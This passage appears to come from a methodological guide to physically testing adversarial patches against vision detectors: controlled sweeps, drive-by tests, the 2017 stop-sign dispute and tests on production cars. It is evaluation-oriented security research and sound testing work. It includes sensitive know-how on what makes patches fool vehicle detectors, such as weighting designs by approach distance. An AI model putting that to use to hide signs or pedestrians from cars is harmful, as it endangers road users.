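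Raw files allow an even cleaner comparison, because the tester can process the same exposure in several ways. If the attack works in one version and not in another, the processing caused the difference. Phone raw files are less useful, since the phone may already have processed them. When Cidon and colleagues converted raw files from two phones with the same software, disagreement between the phones fell by only 11.5% on average.

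Testing on two cameras can show that a result doesn't generalize, but a claim about cameras as a group needs more of them, because each camera then counts as one independent observation. Wei and colleagues' full method worked on all six cameras they tested. Even if those six were a random sample, the formula for a run of successes would give a lower bound of 61% for the share of cameras on which the method works.

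### When one camera is enough

A manufacturer testing its own product can try attacks on that product's camera alone. A patch that hides pedestrians from the camera in its cars is just as dangerous if it fails on an iPhone. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) takes this approach with a commercial face-recognition camera, treating it as a sealed unit and counting a success when it reports an identity other than the authorised user's. Attackers can also target a single camera model. According to *SwitchPatch*, an earlier attack called TPatch requires the attacker to obtain the same camera model as the target vehicle's.

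The tester should then use the actual product, including its lens, firmware and automatic controls, and limit the conclusion to that product. Cidon and colleagues cite reports of phones sold under one model name with different image signal processors, so it is worth testing several units. It is also worth repeating the test after a firmware update. A manufacturer that has kept raw recordings can run them through the new processing without returning to the test track, unless the update also changes the exposure control, which acts before the camera records the raw file.

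## Testing across viewpoint, distance and lighting

After choosing a camera, a tester has to decide where to put it and how to light the scene. A controlled sweep changes these conditions in planned steps while the patch, object and model stay the same. Yuan and Zhang measured an operational envelope this way in rendered scenes. Adding a camera position takes almost no work in a rendered scene, but with a real print someone has to move the tripod each time.

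### Choosing and measuring the conditions

| Condition | How to measure it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Tape or laser, from lens to patch | Not recording the patch's width in pixels as well |
| Horizontal angle | Between the camera's line of sight and a line straight out from the patch | Stepping sideways, which also changes the distance |
| Vertical angle | From the heights of the camera and patch, and the distance between them | Assuming it stays the same as the camera approaches |
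| Rotation | Turn of the patch in its own plane, like a steering wheel | Reporting it together with tilt |
| Illuminance (light falling on a surface, in lux) | Light meter held against the patch | Measuring elsewhere in the room |
| Light colour | Colour meter, or a photograph of a grey card with white balance locked | Copying the number from the lamp's app |

Tests can easily mix up the effects of distance and angle. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026) describes a printed border that surrounds a car's licence plate and interferes with software that reads it. The photographs were taken from a grid of points 5 to 50 feet in front of the plate and up to 20 feet to either side. The outermost point is 76 degrees off to the side in the nearest row but only 22 degrees in the farthest, so the grid has no long-range views at wide angles. Rotating the plate in place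 would have changed the angle while keeping the distance fixed.

The sign's height also affects an attack's success. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) tested attacks on traffic sign detectors and found that raising the sign from 1.5 to 5.5 metres increased an appearing attack's success from 60% to 100% within 10 metres, but reduced it by 25% between 15 and 20 metres.

Test distances should match those in the setting where the attack would be used. Woo and Lee describe overhead footage from about 40 metres, the height of a ten-storey building, and from a drone at about 60 metres, both plausible heights for aerial surveillance. Yan and colleagues tested patches against person detectors at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, which they called near, medium and far range for surveillance, although few security cameras are that close to the people they film.

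Light varies far more than distance. *SLAP* (2020), a study of attacks projected onto road signs, puts the light at sunrise or sunset at about 400 lux on a clear day and 40 lux on an overcast one. Full daylight exceeds 10,000 lux. Zimmer and colleagues held their meter against the sign and tested at about 1,000 lux. An attack may work in only part of this range. Hiding attacks using the fluorescent ink in *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) succeeded more than 80% of the time only below 500 lux, and less than 32% of the time at 3,000 lux.

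The detector's own range limits the distance at which an attack can be tested. In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (2024), Cheng, Hu and colleagues first measured how well three detectors found people without an adversarial patch at up to 50 metres. Beyond 41 metres, most of the detectors found fewer than 60% of the people, so they limited the main attack tests to that distance.

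### One condition at a time, or every combination

The sweep that needs the fewest tests starts from one standard set-up and varies one condition at a time. The other conditions have to stay fixed. In the bottle pilot in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, the second photograph differed from the first in both distance and angle, so the pilot cannot separate their effects. A full grid tests every combination, which is the only sure way to find conditions that matter only in combination.

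Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2019), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, tested every combination of a small set of conditions. They fixed patches to a clear plastic sheet five inches in front of a camera, put a vase 1 to 20 inches behind the sheet, and lit it with a halogen or an LED bulb. The table gives the number of frames, out of 500, in which the detector found the vase when the patch was in the centre.

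| Vase behind sheet | Halogen, no patch | Halogen, white square | Halogen, attack | LED, no patch | LED, white square | LED, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 inch | 182 | 500 | 7 | 0 | 500 | 419 |
| 5 inches | 404 | 500 | 20 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 inches | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 456 | 27 |
| 15 inches | 298 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 inches | 499 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Varying one condition at a time can miss a combination in which the attack fails. At 5 inches under the LED bulb, the attack patch failed in all 500 frames. A tester who started at 10 inches under the halogen bulb and changed only the distance or only the bulb would have missed this. With the patch, the detector found the vase in at most 20 of 500 frames at the other four distances under the halogen bulb, and in 27 at 10 inches under the LED bulb, so the tester would have concluded that the attack works at every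 distance and under both bulbs. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of distance depends on the bulb.

The grid does not show what caused the interaction. The LED bulb was also brighter than the halogen one, so either brightness or colour could be responsible. Moving the vase back also made it look smaller behind a patch that stayed the same size. At 15 and 20 inches, the plain white square hid the vase just as well as the attack did.

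Full grids quickly become expensive. For five distances, seven angles, three light levels and three repeats:

5 × 7 × 3 × 3 = 315 captures per object

Varying one condition at a time would take 13 set-ups, or 39 captures. Also photographing the clean object and a blank patch in every set-up raises the full grid to 945 captures, which would take nearly 16 hours at one a minute. Testing three rotations of the patch as well would bring the total to 2,835.

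Testers can save much of that time by planning the order of work. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero left each patch untouched while they changed the bulb, which was quicker and ensured that a shifted patch could not explain a difference between bulbs. For repeats, however, the tester should take the patch down and put it up again each time. This way, the tester takes the 945 photographs from 105 camera placements, nine at each.

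Three repeats still provide little information about a single combination. A team with a limited budget can therefore photograph each of the 105 combinations once, then use its remaining time to repeat those where the attack seems to start or stop working.

### Changing the light in a room and in software

Sweeps would take much less work if software could imitate the physical changes. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, compared physical and digital changes in a fixed indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. They printed a patch designed to suppress detections from anywhere in the scene, changed its angle and the lighting, then made the corresponding changes digitally. They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), so a lower score means a stronger attack.

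The physical patch worked when tilted up to about 40 degrees in either direction, but stopped working when rotated more than about 20 degrees in its own plane. The digital patch was stronger overall but had similar limits.

Schack and colleagues tested a printed patch and a digital one in light from 4 to 61 lux, with the camera's exposure time fixed. In the strongest light, the printed patch no longer lowered mAP, but the digital patch kept working across the whole range.

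By the reference values in *SLAP*, 61 lux is closer to an overcast sunrise than to a clear one. The printed patch failed at such a low light level because the camera's exposure time could not adjust and the picture became overexposed. A camera with automatic exposure might have given a different result in the same room, so papers need to report light levels together with exposure settings.

A second patch, which had to overlap its target, gave more complicated results. The attack appeared to get stronger as the light rose from 4 to 61 lux, with the detector's confidence in the patched person falling from 0.63 to 0.01. But confidence in the patched tennis racket rose from zero at 6 lux to 0.71 at 61. Schack and colleagues report confidence without this patch only under normal lighting, so overexposure alone may explain some of the change for the person.

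Physical and digital results differed most when the colour of the light changed. In one matched example, mAP was 0.40 under a coloured lamp and 0.14 when software imitated the lamp's effect. Across the full range of hues, the printed patch failed between about 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel (blues and purples). The digital patch weakened only slightly, and at different hues.

A coloured lamp can reduce the contrast between two inks when a software filter does not. Suppose a red ink reflects 80% of red light and 10% of green and blue, and a green ink reflects 80% of green light and 10% of red and blue. Under a blue lamp that emits a tenth as much red and green light as blue, both inks look nearly black, and the contrast between them is a tenth of what it is under white light. Shifting every hue a third of the way round the colour wheel in software changes the colour of both inks but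 keeps the contrast between them.

Schack and colleagues tried to improve the imitation by training a small neural network to adjust hue, brightness, contrast and saturation together. Imitating a single lamp required all four adjustments, and the results still did not fully match the photographs. They trained the network on only 23 images, so a better imitation may be possible. The digital tests also used the original patch file instead of a scan of the print, so part of the gap between 0.40 and 0.14 probably comes from printing.

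### Life-size figures and a screen

In a protocol published in November 2025, Bagley and colleagues designed their cardboard cut-outs and screen for physical tests at a range of distances and angles. They covered distances from 2 to 9 metres, horizontal angles up to 45 degrees to either side and vertical angles up to 20 degrees up or down, all under controlled lighting. They used a black screen and random noise as controls.

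Bagley and colleagues expected attacks to be strongest head-on and to weaken steadily towards the sides. The results only roughly matched this, and some patches still worked at the most extreme angles. Results across distance included large, isolated spikes, which they attribute to factors such as imaging losses and ambient light. Repeating the setup from scratch at the same distance would show whether a spike recurs there or came from one particular placement.

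Displaying an attack on a screen reproduces the effects of perspective, lens blur, camera processing and the loss of detail with distance, but not those of ink, gloss, creases or moving cloth. Screens are particularly unsuitable for testing under different lighting because they produce their own light. Many also change colour or dim when seen from the side, so if an attack is weaker at 45 degrees, the screen may be the cause.

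The cut-outs are also limited by being flat. A cut-out turned 45 degrees looks only 71% as wide as it does from the front, whereas a real person has depth. Bagley and colleagues tested two printed designs on real people who moved and turned. Both designs suppressed some detections but failed in most of the positions tried.

### How a print changes out to 40 metres

Many digital tests imitate distance by shrinking the patch. Cheng and colleagues checked how well this works by printing 54 images and photographing them over five days at seven distances from 4 to 40 metres. On their error scale, the difference between the shrunken files and the photographs grew from about 0.11 at 4 metres to 0.16 at 40 metres.

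They attribute the difference to the air, the camera's optics and sensor, and the filters that cameras apply to make pictures more attractive. Air scatters some of the object's light away and adds light from the sky:

observed colour = object colour × e^(−βd) + sky colour × (1 − e^(−βd))

Here d is the distance and β describes how strongly the air scatters light.

Cheng and colleagues built a converter that imitates all three effects and fitted its 15 adjustable values to their photographs. Its error stayed near 0.11 at every distance. But the air probably matters less than the formula suggests. When visibility is 20 kilometres, air mixes in less than 1% of the sky's colour at 40 metres, so the fitted air effect may partly be correcting for something else.

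The team printed patches 72 by 50 centimetres and photographed people holding them at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres. Optimising a patch with the converter instead of simple shrinking raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 22% to 65%. It reached 74% when they also optimised coarse features for long range and fine ones for short range. Random changes in colour and noise did not substitute for the converter, since making them three and ten times stronger in an earlier method reduced its ASR from 22% to 10% and 8%, respectively.

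The final patch had an average ASR of 73% in digital tests that used the converter, almost the same as the physical result. A digital test can therefore predict average physical ASR well if it simulates distance accurately, at least for a patch optimised with the same converter.

### Reporting a map instead of one average

The results of a sweep should be shown as a map, with one cell for each combination of conditions. Each cell should give counts for both the attack and the control, such as "2 of 3 missed, control 0 of 3". These should be counts of separate placements, not video frames. Cells in which the model cannot find the clean object should be marked separately.

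*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* comes close to this format. It maps success over five distance bands and five angle bands, separately for sun, cloud and night, with more than 200 video frames per cell. The appearing attack worked best at night between 10 and 20 metres but rarely worked within 10 metres on the same nights, a difference that an average for night would have hidden.

Cheng and colleagues also tested their patch at eight extra distances. The first three rows below are theirs, and the last row shows the attack's gain over using no patch.

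| | 5 m | 9 m | 15 m | 21 m | 28 m | 38 m | 45 m | 50 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed with attack | 39% | 41% | 98% | 93% | 97% | 73% | 65% | 100% | 76% |
| Missed with random patch | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 1% | 20% | 100% | 17% |
| Missed with no patch | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 29% | 98% | 16% |
| Attack gain, in points | 39 | 41 | 98 | 93 | 97 | 71 | 36 | 2 | 60 |

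The 100% at 50 metres raises the average ASR, although the detector missed nearly everyone at that distance anyway. The choice of distances matters even where the detector works well. Testing only at 5 and 9 metres would give an ASR of 40%, while testing only at 15, 21 and 28 metres would give 96%. The effect of distance also varies between attacks. This patch was weakest close up, but *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports an attack that was strongest close up, with the detector's average precision rising from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back from 0 to 9 metres.

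A patch's score depends on the distances tested, even when a control is subtracted. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero score a patch by its average attack gain over all 20 combinations of distance, bulb and patch position. The attack in their table scores 54 points, but it would score 24 using only the two shortest distances and 78 using only the two longest. A white square scores 75 points at the two longest distances, so nearly all of the attack's apparent strength there came from covering the vase.

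If a single figure is unavoidable, the tester can weight each cell by how often its conditions occur in use:

weighted ASR = sum, over all cells, of the cell's weight × the cell's ASR

The weights add up to 1, and the tester should choose them before seeing the results. *AngleRoCL* (2025), a paper on printed patches that detectors mistake for stop signs, defines such a measure for viewing angle. Its best physical result was 66%, while the same method averaged 33% in digital tests. The physical tests covered angles up to 70 degrees to either side, and the digital ones up to 90. Even if the digital attack never worked beyond 70 degrees, leaving out those angles would raise its average only to 42%, so the difference in range explains at most 9 points of the 33-point gap. The scenes and the selection of patches also differed.

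Averaging across lighting conditions can hide cases where an attack has the opposite of its intended effect. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, one printed border reduced correct readings by 49% across all physical tests and by 60% in full sunlight. At night with a camera flash, it increased them by 35%, probably because the border helped the software find the brightly reflecting plate. The paper reports this increase separately, but its contour maps of distance and angle don't show it because they average all four lighting conditions.

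## Testing from a moving vehicle

A tripod test shows the positions from which an attack works, but a moving car passes through all those positions within seconds, and its detector receives new pictures throughout. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) studies attacks on models that interpret video. As the camera moves, one fixed texture changes size and position in the picture, passes behind other objects and drifts towards the edge. Severe blur removes the texture's fine detail and weakens the attack.

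### What motion adds to a photograph

Blur depends on how far the car travels while the camera's shutter is open. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a toolkit for testing camera-based navigation, simulates it from this distance:

distance in metres = (speed in km/h ÷ 3.6) × (exposure time in milliseconds ÷ 1,000)

A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 14 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure. Objects straight ahead hardly blur, while those near the edge of the picture or close to the camera blur much more. For example, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels might film a sign 75 centimetres wide and 3 metres to the side of the car's path. At 20 metres, the sign is about 38 pixels wide and blurs by 1 pixel. At 5 metres, it is 150 pixels wide and blurs by about 17.

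The toolkit's formula covers only forward motion, but vibration also rotates the camera. A rotation of a tenth of a degree during the exposure blurs the image by nearly 2 pixels at any distance, so vibration may matter more than forward motion when the sign is far away. Automatic exposure also adds variation, because it takes time to adjust when the car drives out of shade or bright sky appears behind the sign.

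As the car moves, the detector also gets many chances to find the sign. This was central to a 2017 dispute over whether physical attacks threaten cars at all.

### The stop-sign dispute

In July 2017, Jiajun Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that changes in distance and angle stop an attack from working. They altered pictures of stop signs to fool the detector YOLO, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered with the most effective method. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones.

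The attack's effect almost disappeared at the longer distance, but YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs there. Another pattern, made for a classifier, was more effective at the longer distance. It cut YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. The Illinois team suggested that this pattern's coarser features were easier to see from further away.

They then attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times, with a camera on the windscreen and YOLO analysing two frames per second. YOLO rarely made a mistake. In one run, it labelled an altered sign a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. They concluded that a car could still decide correctly by taking a majority vote over recent frames. They gave no speeds or frame totals for these drives. At 30 km/h, two frames per second would mean one picture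 about every 4 metres.

The same month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) proposed a two-stage test in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They first photographed the sign from 15 fixed positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They then mounted a phone on a car and filmed from about 250 feet (76 metres) away until they passed the sign, driving at up to 20 mph (32 km/h). They scored every tenth frame.

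Researchers optimised patterns to make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, using photographs taken from many distances and angles. On the classifier LISA-CNN, a full-sign poster succeeded in every test photograph and every sampled frame of the drive-by video. Black and white stickers succeeded in 100% of the photographs and 84.8% of the frames. On a second classifier, GTSRB-CNN, stickers succeeded in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames. When the sign was unaltered, LISA-CNN read it correctly in every sampled drive-by frame.

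The researchers cropped each picture by hand, so these classifiers never had to find the sign. In their October 2017 reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the other team's photographs and videos. Both detectors found the altered sign in every photograph, and they found altered signs in the videos about as well as real ones. Lu, Sibai and colleagues gave no frame counts because they considered the effect too strong to need significance testing.

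Lu and colleagues argued that close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle because the sign always fills the picture. A detector's boxes are less exact, so the pattern's position within them varies. A test by Eykholt and colleagues partly supports this argument. With looser, partly random crops, the stickers produced the attacker's chosen label an average of 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, so looser cropping reduced targeted success more than it reduced errors overall.

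The October result was also a transfer test, in which patterns made for two small classifiers did not fool detectors. It left open whether patterns made for a detector could. In December, three members of the Illinois team tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They optimised three patterns against Faster R-CNN, using frames from many approaches to a sign, then drove past the printed signs. The first two patterns rarely worked. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN found the sign with the third and most extreme pattern, printed in a dark and a bright version.

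| Print and background | Far, attacked | Far, clean | Medium, attacked | Medium, clean | Near, attacked | Near, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, trees | 0 of 17 | 17 of 17 | 4 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Bright, trees | 0 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 1 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Dark, sky | 14 of 27 | 20 of 27 | 3 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 26 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Bright, sky | 0 of 28 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 13 | 2 of 13 | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 |

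Against trees, the bright print hid the sign in 34 of 35 frames. Against the sky, it hid the sign in 66% of frames, but Faster R-CNN missed the clean sign in 67%, so the attack showed no measured improvement over the clean sign. The clean signs were 20 inches wide and the attacked ones 30, which made the clean signs harder to detect at a distance, so the comparison probably understates the attack's effect.

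In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) tested altered stop signs in a car park. They placed a real stop sign beside each altered one and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN, the detector they had used to make the patterns on the altered signs, found the real sign in every frame. It recognised an altered sign as a stop sign in only one of 1,217 frames across three drives.

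The indoor photographs, taken from fixed positions, did not predict the drive-by results well. A pattern meant to produce the label "person" did so in 87% of photographs but only 47% of video frames. An untargeted pattern fooled the detector in 73% of photographs and in every video frame. The untargeted pattern transferred poorly to other detectors, six of seven of which found the stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs of it.

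Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues also adapted their method to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). In outdoor videos, YOLOv2 missed a sign with their poster in 156 of 215 frames and a sign with their stickers in 146 of 230. The videos started only 30 feet from the sign, and the researchers left moving vehicles as an open question.

The main drive-by tests differed in both the pattern and the model:

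| Test | Pattern made for | What the tested model received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* | YOLO, using single pictures | Whole frames, to YOLO | Rare errors |
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2017 | Classifiers, using many views | Hand-cropped signs, to the same classifiers | 84.8% to 100% of sampled frames misread |
| Lu and colleagues, October 2017 | Classifiers, using many views | Whole frames, to YOLO and Faster R-CNN | Altered signs found about as well as real ones |
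| Chen and colleagues | Faster R-CNN, using simulated views | Whole frames, to Faster R-CNN | Stop sign recognised in 1 of 1,217 frames |

The Illinois team was right that fooling a classifier on cropped signs is weak evidence that an attack will fool a detector. The team also suggested more broadly that movement would defeat physical attacks, but attacks worked despite movement once researchers optimised patterns for a detector and for many views.

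### Running a drive-by test

These early tests suggest a procedure for a sign that is supposed to disappear:

1. Drive towards the clean sign and record the distance at which the detector starts to find it reliably. Begin every scored run further away than this.
2. Keep to a set speed, and log the speed and position for every frame. Satellite positioning can be several metres out, so cones at measured distances provide a useful check.
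3. Alternate clean and attacked runs, using signs of the same size on the same post. Include some runs with an unoptimised print.
4. Before filming, fix the confidence threshold, the frames to be scored and the point at which a run ends. The stickers made by Eykholt and colleagues did especially badly when the sign was partly out of view, so including those frames lowers the success rate.
5. Report missed frames separately for each distance band, for clean and attacked signs, along with the number of runs. Neighbouring frames are too alike to count as separate trials.

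Placing a real sign beside the altered one, as Chen and colleagues did, means both are filmed in the same weather, at the same speed and with the same camera settings. The two signs are at slightly different angles to the camera, so the tester should swap their positions between runs.

### How frame selection changes the result

In a hypothetical drive, a car approaches a patched sign from 40 metres away at a steady 36 km/h. The camera films 30 frames per second, which gives three frames per metre and 120 in total. When the sign is clean, the detector misses it in the first 30 frames and finds it in every frame after that.

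With the patch, the detector also misses the sign in frames 36–40, 46–50, 56–60 and 66–70, as the car bounces over evenly spaced joints in the road. It misses the sign again in frames 94–117, when the car is close to it.

| Frames scored | Missed with patch | Missed when clean | Attack gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 74 (62%) | 30 (25%) | 37 points |
| Every tenth, starting at frame 10 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 50 points |
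| Every tenth, starting at frame 5 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 25 points |
| Last 10 metres only | 24 of 30 (80%) | 0 of 30 | 80 points |

Scoring every tenth frame catches every short gap if the tester starts at frame 10, but misses them all if the tester starts at frame 5. Eykholt and colleagues also tried scoring every fifteenth frame and saw no significant change, but scoring every frame is safer. If the product analyses only one frame in ten, the tester can score all ten possible starting points and report the range.

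Scoring only the last 10 metres gives the highest rate, although the detector had already found the patched sign in 40 earlier frames. A car that stores earlier detections might have registered the sign by then. The attack gain is 0, 50, 17 and 80 points in the four 10-metre bands, from farthest to nearest, and a single rate would not show this variation.

Speed also affects the average. If the car halved its speed for the last 10 metres, that band would contain 60 frames instead of 30. The overall miss rate would rise from 62% to 65%, even if the miss rate at each distance stayed the same.

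One solution is to give every distance band equal weight. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this for posters that detectors mistake for stop signs. On YOLOv4, the attack success rate averaged 64% over six bands, ranging from 100% within 10 metres to 17% between 25 and 30 metres.

### Recent tests and their limits

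Zimmer and colleagues drove past signs carrying their near-infrared patterns in 2025, starting 30 metres away. Across five scenarios, the attack success rate was 79.8% to 99.4% at 10 km/h and 84.4% to 98.0% at 30 km/h. The averages were 91% and 89%, so tripling the speed made little difference overall. However, they scored cropped frames, so this result has the same limitation as the classifier tests of 2017.

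Cao and colleagues tested full frames while driving towards a person wearing a patch, but only at about 7 km/h and from 20 metres away. They acknowledge that the background, light and exact positions may have varied between the baseline and attack recordings. Repeated runs that alternate between baseline and attack would show how much these differences matter.

The low speeds are partly for safety. *ARMOR* (2026), which presents a way to train more robust aerial detectors, tested motion blur with three palm-sized toy cars because driving real cars fast in a small area was too dangerous. Even with blur, the patches reduced confidence to 0.11 on an undefended detector and 0.23 on one with ordinary fine-tuning. Confidence stayed at 0.59 on the detector trained with the paper's method. Blur therefore doesn't reliably protect a detector, although toy cars can't reproduce the vibration or changing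 view from a full-size vehicle.

Small robots make it easier to repeat runs. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports steering errors over ten trials and found that attacks worked best at 1 to 2 metres per second. The attacks altered the camera's input in software, so the paper shows how to measure the effect of speed but not whether a printed pattern would still work at those speeds.

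Other recent tests involve no movement. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) photographed A4 prints of altered signs from fixed positions. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used the 2017 sticker method on a real speed-limit sign, but photographed it from only four distances, the longest 4.58 metres. It tested each of the four views on four classifiers, for a total of 16 results.

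The road tests described here that report a speed all stayed at or below about 32 km/h, and most took place in fair conditions. Attacks could work better or worse at motorway speed or in heavy rain. Blur may destroy a fine pattern, but it can also make the clean sign harder to detect. A faster car has fewer frames in which to detect the sign, which helps an attack that hides it, but the attack has to work from further away, where the pattern covers fewer pixels.

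Testers can reproduce some effects of high speed without driving fast. By the formula above, a car at 30 km/h with a 33-millisecond exposure produces about the same forward-motion blur as one at 100 km/h with a 10-millisecond exposure. A grey filter over the lens prevents overexposure, and keeping roughly three frames in ten reproduces the greater distance the faster car travels between frames. Testers still need to drive at full speed to study the effects of stronger vibration, road spray and the car's behaviour.

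## Testing complete commercial driving systems

In most road tests, researchers film from a moving car and run their own detector on the video. A production car has its own detector, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. Testers see only what the dashboard shows or what the car does, and several stages of software come between the detector and either one.

### From a wrong frame to a wrong response

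The detector's output usually goes to a tracker. In 2023, Wang and colleagues described common trackers by two numbers, H and R. The tracker starts following an object once the detector has found it in H consecutive frames, and drops it once the detector has missed it in R consecutive frames. Baidu's driving software, Apollo, uses H = 4 and R = 6, while one research tracker uses R = 40. At 20 frames per second, 40 frames last two seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels 27 metres.

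An attack can completely fail or completely succeed against Apollo with the same frame-level attack success rate (ASR), depending on when the detector starts missing the sign. For example, a patch that makes the detector miss a sign in every other frame has an ASR of 50%. Apollo's tracker never starts following the sign if the misses begin as soon as it comes into view, but never drops it if they begin after tracking has started.

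Some cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it. Others combine the camera's readings with speed limits stored in a map, so the dashboard may show the correct limit even if an attack has hidden the sign from the camera. Testers can rule out the map's influence by using a private road or a sign whose limit differs from the mapped one. A product's display rules may also stop it from showing the driver a sign it has recognised.

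Even when an attack makes a car act wrongly, the car may not crash. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) simulated OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, together with emergency braking, collision warnings and a driver who reacts to danger. Patches often stopped OpenPilot from detecting the vehicle ahead at close range. But OpenPilot also braked late and hard without any attack, so near misses, like missed detections, need to be compared with a baseline run without the patch.

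### One production car in 2019

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) reported the first such test on a commercial sign recognition system. They worked for Harman, a car electronics supplier, and altered speed limit signs so that the car would read a different limit. They had no access to the car's model, so they made the signs using their own classifiers.

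They expected fewer than 5% of the signs to fool the car. To avoid printing hundreds of failures, they first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television and photographed them from various distances and angles. They then ran the photographs through a classifier other than the one used to make each sign. About 100 candidates fooled this second classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it classified the clean sign correctly. The team chose the final set from these by hand, based partly on how visible the changes were.

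The researchers placed the printed signs among clean ones around a test track in the Negev desert and drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. They recorded the system's output from the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's electronic units. The car read some altered signs correctly, read others as the speed limit the attacker had chosen, and did not register the rest. Sometimes its sign recognition froze for about a minute.

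About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap. However, the printed signs had already passed a demanding selection. If 40% of the 100 shortlisted signs would have fooled the car and none of the others would have, the rate among all 1,500 candidates would be under 3%.

The 40% also depends on how Morgulis and colleagues classified the reactions. They counted a freeze as a success and no reaction as a failure, although no reaction would be a success for an attack meant to hide the sign. They could not determine why the system froze, and the paper gives no matching figures for clean signs, so it is hard to tell whether the altered signs caused the freezes.

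### Measured detection rates in a simulated car

In the 2023 study described earlier, Wang and colleagues fed detection rates from real printed stop signs into a driving simulator. The simulated car combined a standard tracker, Apollo's route planner and OpenPilot's speed control. They tested five combinations of an attack and a detector, and none made the car cross the stop line.

They then redesigned the attacks for an approaching car. Earlier designs weighted every apparent size of the sign equally, but when a car approaches at constant speed, the sign appears small for much longer than it appears large. The new designs weighted each size by how long it appears, and focused on distances at which the car could still stop and the detector could find the unaltered sign.

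The table shows results for three attacks. RP2 is the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, and FTE comes from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. Each crossing rate comes from ten runs. A dash marks a speed left out because the car did not always stop for the clean sign.

| Attack and detector | Version | Frame-level ASR | Crossed line at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
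| RP2, YOLOv2 | Original | 71.2% | 0% | – | – |
| RP2, YOLOv2 | Redesigned | 87.8% | 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | Original | 53.3% | 0% | 0% | – |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | Redesigned | 70.4% | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | Original | 41.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | Redesigned | 62.3% | 10% (with a further change to the pattern) | 80% | 100% |

The redesigned FTE attack on YOLOv5 had an attack success rate of 62.3% at 35 mph and made the car cross the line every time. The original RP2 attack on YOLOv2 had a higher success rate, 71.2% at 25 mph, but never made the car cross the line. The location of the misses affected whether the car crossed more than their number did.

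The vehicle's settings also affected the result. The original FTE attack on YOLOv5 never succeeded at 35 mph in the main test, but with Apollo's tracker settings and gentler braking it succeeded in 20% of runs. With the settings of Autoware, another driving program, it succeeded in 50%. A car needs about 36 metres to stop from 35 mph when braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, the gentler of the two rates tested, and about 20 metres at 6 metres per second squared. With gentler braking, the attack therefore has to hide the sign only at long range, where it works best.

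An earlier adversarial T-shirt, used without the redesign, led the simulated car to hit a pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, so the study does not show that older attacks are generally harmless.

The simulator probably made the attacks look weaker than they were. It removed detections at random, which scatters the misses, whereas real misses tend to occur in runs. A tracker drops a sign only after consecutive misses, so real footage with the same average ASR could have produced more crossings.

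### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues presented the commercial test mentioned earlier at the security conference NDSS in 2025. They rebuilt three published attacks and tested them on four production car models, using stop signs and speed limit signs. This gave 30 combinations, each run three times at about 5 mph.

Every run succeeded in two of the 30 combinations, and none succeeded in the other 28. The overall success rate was therefore 6 out of 90 runs, or 6.67%, far below the 51.6% average that the original papers reported when transferring their attacks to other models.

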